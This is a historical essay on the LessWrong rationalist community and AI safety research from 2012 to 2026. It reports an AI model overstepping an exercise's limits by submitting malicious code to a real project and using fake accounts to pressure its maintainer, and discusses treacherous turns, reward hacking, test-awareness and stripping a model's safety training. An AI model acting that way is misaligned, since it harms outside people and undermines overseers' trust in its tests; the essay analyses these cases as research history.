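Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to Christianity, because it promises either paradise or the end of the world. In 2018, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treated Roko's basilisk as implicit religion, in which people who consider themselves secular reproduce religious patterns. The basilisk is an all-powerful judge that punishes those who knew of it and failed to serve it, much like the God of Pascal's wager. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's visions of the future amount to an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to one technology can solve and offers an escape from death.

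Some members saw the resemblance to religion and didn't mind. In the 2014 survey, one respondent in ten chose "atheist and spiritual". One of them explained in the comments that they enjoyed the community's winter solstice celebration, found parts of the Sequences deeply moving, and thought members worried far too much about looking like a cult.

When a respondent regretted that the *2014 Less Wrong Census/Survey* had no question on the basilisk, a second replied that hardly anyone believed in it, just as few Scientologists know their church's more arcane doctrines. A third compared the basilisk to the Catholic Church's teaching on abortion, which matters less to the faith than the death of Jesus but gets far more attention from outsiders. Someone objected that the Church campaigns on abortion and changes the lives of people who aren't Catholic, while nobody was campaigning for the basilisk.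 Alexander never asked about the basilisk, so there is no figure for how many members took it seriously.

A resemblance to religion can explain an idea's appeal and is a good reason to check the idea more carefully, but it can't show that the idea is false. Nuclear war would also be an apocalypse, and people had good reason to worry about it in 1962. Becker doubts that the promised technologies will arrive at all, but for AI that position has become much harder to hold since he published his book.

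The surveys fit the religious reading in one way. In 2011, the most involved members agreed with Yudkowsky more than casual readers did about many-worlds, God, the danger of AI and how soon the Singularity would come. A church would show this pattern, but so would a physics department, where the people who have studied longest agree most with the textbook. The test that separates the two is whether more committed members are surer of something they would want to be true.

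Cryonics is the easiest of these subjects to compare to faith in an afterlife, because only it offered members a way to survive their own deaths before any Singularity. But the median member gave it a 10% chance, which would be very low for such a faith. In 2011, the most involved members gave it a lower chance than the others did, mainly because fewer of them gave estimates above 50%. Some respondents were tired of the subject. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 252 of 1,766 people (14%) named this side of the site's philosophy as one of their main frustrations with the site.

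## 2012 to 2018: deep learning changes the agenda while the community disperses

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had its first big success in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised most of the field. Two years later, respondents to LessWrong's 2014 survey gave a median date of 2090 for the Singularity. In the years after the contest, prominent AI researchers began to take seriously the community's main worry, that advanced AI could be dangerous, while many of the community's best-known writers left the site.

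### A network that learned to see

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a network with about 60 million adjustable numbers, called weights. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards designed for video games. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which relied on image features chosen by experts.

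A network like this starts with random weights, so its first guesses are worthless. A formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit of weight)

After hundreds of thousands of these steps, the network can recognise a cat, although no programmer has described a cat to it and nobody can find such a description by reading its weights. Friendly AI writers had mostly pictured programmers choosing an AI's goals and writing them into code.

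DeepMind, one of the companies that turned this method into agents, had early ties to the community. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, and had posted on the SL4 list before he criticised Yudkowsky's strategy in 2008. He and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Jaan Tallinn also invested. The summit, which the Singularity Institute ran to win support for its mission, thus helped to finance a company that wanted to build general AI as soon as it could.

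Legg was as worried as anyone at the institute. In an interview posted on LessWrong in 2011, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. His date was about six decades earlier than the median in the 2014 survey, and it looks much more plausible now.

In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen and the score. It had to learn each game from scratch, but its design was the same for every game, a step away from the single-purpose systems of the previous decade. Google bought the company in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale.

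### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Much of it was familiar to LessWrong readers, including a discussion of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, but Bostrom organised the arguments for people who had never seen the site. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He also argued that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, since a machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of proving theorems would both benefit from having more resources and not being switched off.

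Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in tests may mean very little. Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is dangerous. A safe AI always passes the test, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance of danger is:

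(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.4%

If a dangerous AI recognises the test and always passes, the figure stays at 20%, and the inspector has learned nothing.

The book sold well and reached some powerful readers. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought DeepMind's founders together with university researchers and MIRI staff. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls it a landmark and reports that more than 8,000 people signed the resulting open letter. Musk gave $10 million for research grants. In a survey of possible research topics, FLI thanked MIRI and Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, for their technical agenda. It also thanked the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell. Three years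 earlier, Karnofsky had complained that MIRI had few impressive endorsements.

The letter was mild, though. Its signers called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, which people could support without believing that AI might kill everyone. The signatures show that AI safety had become a respectable subject, but not that the signers agreed with Yudkowsky. Belfield suggests that the activists of 2015 had influence partly because they acted before companies and governments had settled how to talk about the subject.

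Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit laboratory that would share its work widely. Sutskever, from the ImageNet team, became its research director. Scott Alexander objected almost at once, arguing that if AI could go quickly from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, publishing the method would give it to everyone, including the most careless people. OpenAI later released much less of its work and set up a company to raise money.

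In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another ten years. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and strong players often can't explain why a position looks good. AlphaGo learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing millions of games against itself, and used that judgement to decide which moves to examine further.

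### Writers leave for their own blogs

Alexander published his criticism of OpenAI on Slate Star Codex, the blog he had started in February 2013, and many LessWrong readers followed him there. The LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* dates the departure of many core members to around 2013. LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak, but by 2016 far fewer people were posting.

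Some of the reasons for the dispersal were signs of success. MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research, as he had always intended, and CFAR developed its techniques mostly offline. A growing number of members lived near each other in the San Francisco Bay Area and could talk in person. Other writers wanted a blog where they didn't have to wonder whether a subject suited LessWrong.

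Those who stayed had worse problems. Volunteers ran the site on ageing software. In 2014 a moderator banned a user who had been downvoting everything certain members wrote, but the user kept coming back under new names. The voting system that Yudkowsky had praised in 2009 depended on honest voting, and a volunteer with little time could not do much to stop someone from abusing it.

The community shrank less than its site did. The organisers of the 2016 census called it a "diaspora" survey because so many of the people they wanted to reach were now on Tumblr, Facebook and personal blogs. With people spread across these sites, a good argument on one blog no longer reached everybody, and later writers had no common archive where they could find it.

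### Effective altruists take up AI risk

Some former LessWrong regulars put their energy into effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with limited resources. Its early members mostly recommended charities that fight disease in poor countries. By the middle of the decade, many of them also wanted to fund work on AI. They often compared causes by splitting the value of a donation into three factors:

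good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor favours causes that others neglect. Another $1 million increases spending by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.017% in a field that spends $6 billion, roughly what the United States was spending on biosecurity. If the other factors were equal, the money would do 600 times as much good in the smaller field.

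But nobody could measure the middle factor for AI safety. If the problem was impossible to work on in 2015, that factor was close to zero and the neglect didn't matter. The journalist Dylan Matthews raised another objection after a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters. Speakers had multiplied a tiny reduction in extinction risk by an astronomical number of future people. He complained that with numbers that large, almost any speculative project would beat feeding the hungry.

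Karnofsky, who had criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012, also came to support funding this work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million to MIRI, whose staff had worried about the problem longest, and $30 million to OpenAI, which was building AI. Both grants were for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the movement's influence as one of the main forces behind AI safety research. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers that dealt with safety but not with the ethics of present-day systems. By then, MIRI's few technical papers of 2013 were a small part of a large field.

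### From ideal agents to trained systems

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei was the first author, and Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first mathematics workshop in 2012, was a co-author. The paper described five problems that people could study with existing systems, using a cleaning robot as an example.

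| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because going around it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess instead of cleaning it |
| Scalable oversight | Clean badly where its owner rarely has time to check |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Changed conditions | Use habits from an office that are dangerous in a factory |

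Roytburg and Miller connect several of these to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios. The vase is a small version of what happens to the mother in the story of the Outcome Pump, and reward hacking resembles AIXI seizing its own reward channel. Unlike with the earlier scenarios, a student could now build a simulated robot, watch it hack its reward and try to fix it. But a fix for a cleaning robot might fail on a machine smarter than the student.

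MIRI moved in the same direction for a while. In 2016 three researchers, half of its team, began studying what would happen if techniques like those of the day produced general AI. MIRI listed eight problems. One was how a classifier could detect ambiguity in its training data. If every training photograph with a tank shows a cloudy day and every one without a tank shows a sunny day, the classifier should ask for help when it sees a tank in sunshine. Another was how to get an AI to produce typical examples of a concept. An AI that has studied 100 burritos should make normal ones, even though a tiny burrito is cheaper and still counts as a burrito.

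MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk at the main effective altruism conference of 2017, assumed that future systems would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning. But within about a year, MIRI's researchers had mostly put the eight problems aside because they could not see how to make enough progress on them.

Teams at OpenAI and DeepMind had more success with a different approach. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise and hard to define in code. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and a second network learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted these choices:

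P(person prefers clip A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 88%. The robot then trained to get high scores, the person compared some of its new attempts, and the scores improved. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took the person less than an hour.

This was a practical answer to part of the problem in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", because people didn't have to list everything they wanted if they could recognise it when they saw it. But it failed when a person rewarded behaviour that only looked right. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it.

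*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Legg co-wrote, turned the method into a research plan. The system learns a reward function from people's feedback, then learns to act to earn that reward. When a task is too hard for a person to judge, AI assistants trained the same way would help judge it. This might work if judging a task is easier than doing it, but the assistants could pass on their own mistakes.

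MIRI had looked for proofs that an ideal agent would keep its goals however often it rewrote itself. The newer researchers instead wanted training methods that produced good behaviour in the cases they could test, even without a guarantee that it would hold in other cases.

### Christiano's bet on ordinary methods

Christiano gave the reasons for this choice in November 2016. By "prosaic" AI he meant a system that can do what people do and is built by scaling up existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build AI this way, and that nobody would know how to align it if they did.

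Christiano's main point was that researchers had no good reason to wait. Suppose several designs are possible, each needs its own solution, and the most likely design has a 20% chance of being the right one. Someone who prepares for that design now has a 20% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most five times as productive. That isn't a large loss, and it would be smaller if the solutions overlapped. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth about ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that soon was more likely to be prosaic.

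He knew that people at MIRI thought aligning such a system was probably impossible. He answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that their arguments were nowhere near rigorous enough. If they were right, he wanted strong evidence, because that might persuade AI developers to change course or agree to slow down.

Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models (Filan, 2021).

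MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written mostly in Soares's voice, took the opposite view. MIRI expected that current systems would remain "too opaque to align in practice" even if they became much more reliable. Soares repeated Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution to argue that developers could train a large system towards one target and end up with a system that pursued another, without understanding why.

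MIRI therefore wanted an alternative to the training method itself, one that would be transparent from the start. Soares admitted that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He valued them for "deconfusion", his word for becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but can now be handled by a good student.

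MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a reason to publish them. Anna Salamon recalled that its researchers had even checked carefully whether logical induction, a 2016 result about giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was too dangerous to release. Secrecy makes sense to someone who thinks a better theory of intelligence would also help careless developers. But it kept outsiders from checking MIRI's unpublished work, and MIRI had turned to mathematics in 2013 partly to make such checking possible.

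In 2020 MIRI announced that this research had largely failed. Christiano was right that researchers should prepare for prosaic AI, and the reasons to do so were much stronger than his 10% estimate suggested. But MIRI's failure doesn't show that he was right about whether prosaic AI can be aligned.

### The relaunch and the Alignment Forum

In late 2016, while this argument was going on across several blogs, Salamon asked people to come back to LessWrong. She thought a community trying to solve hard problems needed one place where members could expect each other to have read the same arguments. Habryka's team, which then took over the site, had much the same aim. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, it was the first team to work on the site full time, and its members hoped to speed up intellectual progress on the world's most important problems.

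The new version opened for public testing in September 2017. Yudkowsky serialized his book *Inadequate Equilibria* there that autumn, which gave former readers a reason to visit. Users with more karma now had stronger votes, so a hostile newcomer could do less damage. The change also gave established members more power over what others saw, which critics of the voting had complained about in 2009. Activity recovered and then held steady.

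The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Every post on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where most of the discussion is meant to happen, but the forum shows only selected work on alignment. Researchers at OpenAI or DeepMind might not want to send a colleague to a site where the next post was about cryonics or dating. *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of the LessWrong team, says researchers can link to the forum's versions professionally without explaining the odd subjects around them. In its first weeks, the forum reprinted Christiano's essay on prosaic AI and mathematical exercises from MIRI.

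### What the early writers got wrong about design

Yudkowsky had not expected a network that nobody understood to become generally intelligent. In essays from late 2008, he criticised people who copied surface features of the brain and hoped that intelligence would appear. He thought builders would need to know why their design worked, but most of the people who built the current systems lacked that knowledge.

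In the comments on the 2022 post, a long-standing reader traced the mistake to Yudkowsky's view of the brain. Around 2007, Yudkowsky had drawn on evolutionary psychologists who saw the brain as a collection of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for a particular job. A rival theory held that the brain mostly uses a few simple learning rules, and that its complexity comes from what it learns. The commenter said the success of deep learning had proved the rival theory right, and called the Sequences "tragically flawed" in some of their foundations.

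Another reader asked which passage in the Sequences was false. The critic replied with quotations showing what Yudkowsky had been reading and what he wrote elsewhere, and said the criticism was about influence. The reader was not satisfied, and had some reason not to be, since most of the essays on evidence and self-deception would be just as good whichever theory of the brain is correct.

The critic also overstated the evidence. A learning rule that works in a computer may not be the one the brain uses, and people clearly inherit some drives, such as hunger. But whether people learn or inherit their values still matters for friendly AI. If they learn most of them from experience, a system trained on a huge amount of human writing has a fair chance of learning them too, including the 235 drives that the programmers in Yudkowsky's 2004 example left out. But if the values depend on inherited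 mechanisms, the system could learn to describe them without having them.

Early writers had thought about learned goals as well as coded ones. In Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiling faces, the AI got its goal from training. The tanks in MIRI's 2016 list came from a story he liked to tell, probably a legend, about an army neural network that was meant to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather. These warnings fit deep learning much better than the AI designs of the same period do.

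### Whether language models refute the early warnings

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, made the disagreement about values concrete. If someone asks such a model to get their mother out of a burning building, it doesn't suggest blowing up the gas main. FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports an earlier objection of this kind. Garfinkel pointed out that machines already learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either, so he saw no reason why they couldn't learn human preferences.

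Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people at MIRI should now think alignment easier than they used to. He separated three things that the debate had run together:

1. An AI can understand what people value.
2. People can get a usable statement of those values out of a machine, so that they can ask it whether an outcome is good.
3. An AI can be motivated to act on those values.

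Barnett's argument was about the second. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to manage the first, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 had achieved the third. In 2016 Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he said that *Fantasia* gave a fairly realistic picture of AI in the scene where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and give its answer in plain English.

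MIRI's defenders replied that the third had always been the hard part. Soares had written that most of the problem lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less in choosing a target. On this view, GPT-4's good answers about ethics are no more reassuring than a con artist's, since a con artist can know exactly what people want and use that knowledge against them.

The record supports some of what each side said. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science. This mattered because they had assumed that by the time a machine could explain human values, it would be too late to ask. In 2010 someone joked on the site that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." But MIRI's 2017 agenda already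 proposed that machines learn values from data, the way they learn to recognise cats, and warned that understanding a goal would not make a machine pursue it. Barnett was wrong if he meant that MIRI had added the third problem afterwards, but he has said he didn't, and a year later he regretted his careless wording.

His argument holds up only in part. One of the two difficulties did turn out to be much smaller than the early writers expected, but whether that makes the whole task easy depends on how often a system that can identify the right answer also acts on it.

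### A model that knew and attacked anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In one run it attacked an unrelated, real software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that the safeguards against hacking used on Anthropic's general-release models were switched off for the exercise.

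Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the attack in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts to its summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let it continue in some runs and asked it in others whether the attack would be acceptable.

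With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

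The models' written reasoning explains part of the gap. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any thought about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, for bad reasons such as the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is about 1, which makes it almost no evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is also what Yudkowsky's clever arguer did.

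This is good evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing values and acting on them. It is weaker evidence for the idea that usually accompanied it, that a machine would have its own goal, foreign to people, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task that people had given it. The researchers suggest that its training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult work, but they couldn't test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

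The results also bear on Barnett's idea of asking a model to judge outcomes. A second copy of Mythos 5 with all 16 facts could have warned that the attack was wrong. The copy would usually have missed this if it had known only what the model knew in the original incident, so the information given to such a check limits how reliable it can be.

Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, produced no attacks. But it also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, and the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. To that extent, the result is subject to the problem Bostrom described in 2014, that a model which recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

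## 2019 to 2026: AI becomes the site's main subject

Posts about experiments on AI models are now common on LessWrong, but no subject dominated the site for several years after its 2017 relaunch. The site's team sorts posts under six core topics: rationality, AI, "world modeling" (how some part of the world works), "world optimization" (how to improve it), community, and practical advice. In 2021 none of the six covered more than 30% of posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a far larger language model than any before it, in 2020, but members were also busy with the pandemic, and Zvi Mowshowitz posted a long Covid update almost every week.

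In April 2022 the number of AI posts shot up, while the numbers for most other topics, including the site's older subjects, stayed about level. Visitors saw less of the older subjects because AI made up a larger share of posts. For example, if AI posts start at 30% of the total and triple in number while everything else stays the same, their share rises to 56%. By that autumn, the front page was often almost entirely about AI.

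### What happened in April

The team member who wrote the post thought several things had happened at once. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He labelled it an April Fools' post but seemed to mean most of it. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time, and that people should aim to improve its chances anyway and so die with more dignity. If p is the probability of survival, he measured dignity on this scale:

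dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both double the odds. The second improvement saves 167 times as many lives in expectation. The scale fits badly with the expected-value reasoning the community had taught for years, but it gave people who thought the situation nearly hopeless a reason to keep working. Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage desperate schemes, including unethical ones, by people who felt they had nothing left to lose.

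In June he followed this with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave more than forty numbered reasons to expect disaster. One of the main reasons was that people have to get alignment right the first time they build a dangerously capable AI. Paul Christiano replied two weeks later, agreeing with much of the list, but he thought Yudkowsky was confusing two claims. In Christiano's view, people may get only one try with the first system that could kill everyone, but they can still learn a great deal from the failures of weaker systems before that.

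Also in the first week of April, Google announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written descriptions. The team member thought all this "threw a brick through the overton window", meaning it suddenly widened the range of opinions people could voice without seeming extreme. New training programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine were also producing full-time alignment researchers, who wrote about their work on the site.

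Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because so many came in one spring. Yudkowsky's posts and the new systems fit a sudden jump better than the training programmes do, but the programmes help explain why the number of posts stayed high. ChatGPT can't have started the change, because OpenAI didn't release it until 30 November.

### How the site responded

The team was unsure whether to mind. It might be fine for a lot of people to work on what the team considered the most important problem in the world. But the team worried that people with other things to contribute would see nothing but AI and leave. It also thought AI research needed the site's original subject. AI raised philosophical and political questions that people easily get confused about, and the team believed that a culture of careful reasoning was the community's main advantage in working on them. (The post mentions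 a prominent AI researcher who disagreed.)

In 2009 Yudkowsky had dealt with a similar worry by banning AI from the site for two months. The team now tried to make the other subjects easier to find:

- It had Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR instructor, turn CFAR's workshop handbook into a series of posts.
- It made a selection from the Sequences that a newcomer could read in a weekend.
- It began rotating older series of essays on the front page, and limited random recommendations from the archive to rationality and world modelling.
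- In January 2023 it gave new posts on those two topics a bonus in the default ranking.

Readers could also adjust the ranking themselves. If someone set AI to −50, an AI post with 60 points was ranked for them as if it had 10. Some members suggested moving all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum, but the team wanted that forum to stay selective and thought moving the posts wouldn't change what people were thinking about.

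A better ranking of posts couldn't produce good ones on other subjects. The team most wanted essays on thinking by people who had accomplished something difficult, and those people were increasingly working on AI. The team considered much of the remaining writing about rationality ungrounded and didn't want to encourage more of it.

### Members for and against

Some of the complaints were about quality. One reader of *So, geez there’s a lot of AI content these days* read almost none of the AI posts because there were too many. The posts also rarely cited earlier work, so the reader couldn't tell whether a familiar-looking argument contained anything new. Another reader, who had been on the site from the start, came almost entirely for the AI posts and enjoyed disagreeing with them, which happened often.

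Others found the subject upsetting. A non-technical reader in a rural area wrote that discussions of AI caused them severe anxiety. They had hidden the topic but kept running into it in posts with other labels. When someone suggested that this reader could probably contribute to the field, a software engineer with three children replied that this was unrealistic for many readers. He said he could probably learn to do AI research, but he would have to restart his career on lower pay, perhaps in another city.

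The team asked for general feedback in December 2023 and got similar responses. An alignment researcher said working with people on LessWrong was far better than years in academia. A software developer said he could no longer recommend the site in good faith, because he couldn't tell whether the technical AI posts were right. He wondered whether people were upvoting posts they couldn't judge because the subject sounded important, and suggested splitting the site in two, as MIRI and CFAR had once split. Another member said an AI post could get a high score without being very good.

 

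In the 2023 survey, 452 people rated whether LessWrong's heavy focus on AI had been good for the world, from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). The median was 7, and 74% answered 6 or higher. This is clear support, but respondents were rating the effect on the world and could give a high score without wanting to read AI posts themselves. People who had left because of the AI posts were also unlikely to take the survey. "AI content" was a common answer to both the question about the best thing on LessWrong and the question about the worst.

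### What the AI posts were about

Researchers later compared 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They first read a small sample closely and found two ways of writing about danger. In "abstract" posts, writers reason about future machines that pursue their own goals. One post argues that if a machine carried out a randomly chosen plan for some superhuman feat, such as inventing fast brain emulation, the plan would very probably kill everyone. "Tangible" posts start from what current systems can do, usually when used by someone with bad intentions. One describes removing the safety training from a model that Meta had released, using one graphics card and less than $200.

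To sort the rest, the researchers wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind. A program then measured how close each post was in meaning to these sentences and gave it two scores, one for each kind:

score = 0.7 × (similarity to the closest sentence) + 0.3 × (average similarity to all 32)

The program labelled each post by its higher score. To check the labels, three people independently labelled 40 posts and then agreed on an answer for each. The program matched 34 of these answers (85%). Before the three discussed their labels, any two of them had agreed about 80% of the time, so the distinction is not sharp.

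The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. The researchers also placed each post on a continuous scale from abstract to tangible and dropped the 45% of posts with the least certain classifications. On that measure, the average moved by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium change. The change around GPT-4's release in March 2023 was smaller (0.29) and no longer significant under stricter filters.

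Part of the shift may reflect new vocabulary. At least one of the typical "tangible" sentences mentions ChatGPT, which didn't exist when the earlier posts were written, and this would make later posts look more tangible. Even after the shift, about 60% of the posts were abstract.

The researchers concluded that most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, and reported an overlap of 94% when they included posts with uncertain labels. They presumably counted a single post as both kinds if it scored high enough on both, since there were about 450 authors and fewer than 350 posts counted as tangible, too few for 94% of authors to have written a separate post of each kind. Among the most clear-cut posts, the overlap was only 2.3%. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that many posts mix the two, for instance by reporting an experiment on a current model and then discussing what it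 implies for a superhuman one.

### Members after 2014

The site's survey had 3,083 respondents in 2016 but mostly lapsed until a volunteer called Screwtape revived it in 2022. The table compares the last of Alexander's surveys with *2022 Survey Results* and the two surveys after it.

| | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,503 | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Average age | 27.7 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
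| Work or study in AI | 2.8% | 17.2% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Had read all or almost all of the Sequences | 28.4% | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Median date for the Singularity | 2090 | 2043 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Median chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 80% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Average chance that someone alive now reaches 1,000 | 24.6% | 35.5% | 33.0% | 37.1% |

The expected date of the Singularity changed the most. In every survey from 2011 to 2016, a quarter of the people who gave a date chose 2150 or later. In 2023, a quarter chose 2060 or later.

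However, these are mostly different people. In 2023, 55% of respondents had found the community within the previous five years, and only 31% said they had taken an earlier survey. The average age rose by less than three years between 2014 and 2023, so newcomers were still replacing many of the people who left. *2022 Survey Results* suggests that people probably find LessWrong at a certain age and later grow out of it.

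The smaller surveys also seem to have reached more committed members, judging by how many respondents had finished the Sequences. In 2011, such members expected the Singularity sooner than others did, so the difference in samples may explain some of the shift in predicted dates, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. The 2022 median was earlier than the dates given by about three quarters of respondents in 2016. If opinions had not changed, most of the 2022 sample would have had to come from the quarter who expected the Singularity soonest.

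Members' estimates of the chance of catastrophe changed surprisingly little, given how much sooner they expected the Singularity. In 2014 many of them thought the Singularity would come after 2100, outside the period the question covered. By 2023 nearly all of them expected it within that period, yet the median chance of avoiding a catastrophe had fallen by only 15 points. In 2024 Screwtape corrected the confusing question to ask for the chance of a catastrophe. The median answer was 30%, which the table shows as a 70% chance of avoiding one, but members disagreed widely, and a quarter of respondents answered about 65% or more. The published results don't include the older question about which disaster was most likely, so we can't tell from them whether members now rank AI above pandemics.

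The 2023 survey also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts. The median answer was 2030, which no longer looks early compared with the forecasts of late 2026. But members could also expect progress too soon. They gave a median chance of 60% that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, and it came out in August 2025.

By 2024, 59% of survey respondents used language models at least once a day. The median respondent valued a month of LessWrong at 0.9 months of a chatbot. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which stayed open into January 2026, dropped the questions about language models to keep the survey short. One reader was disappointed that it didn't ask whether a chatbot had ever talked anyone into a delusion.

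### MIRI asks governments to stop AI

MIRI announced in 2020 that its main line of research had largely failed. It abandoned its technical programme because its researchers had no other approach that they expected to work in time, not for lack of money. Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.1 million in 2019 and a larger grant in 2020, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, donated several million dollars more in 2021.

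If nobody can solve alignment quickly, the remaining option is to get more time. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful models. He wanted governments to enforce it even if that meant bombing a data centre that broke the rules. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was now putting policy and public communication first. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse. MIRI continued some technical research, but its team working on the mathematics of ideal agents left that year.

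MIRI had cut back its outreach in 2013, partly because researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige with the public. By 2024 it wanted to tell the public directly that AI would probably kill everyone, which most academic groups did not believe. Bostrom's institute at Oxford also closed in April 2024.

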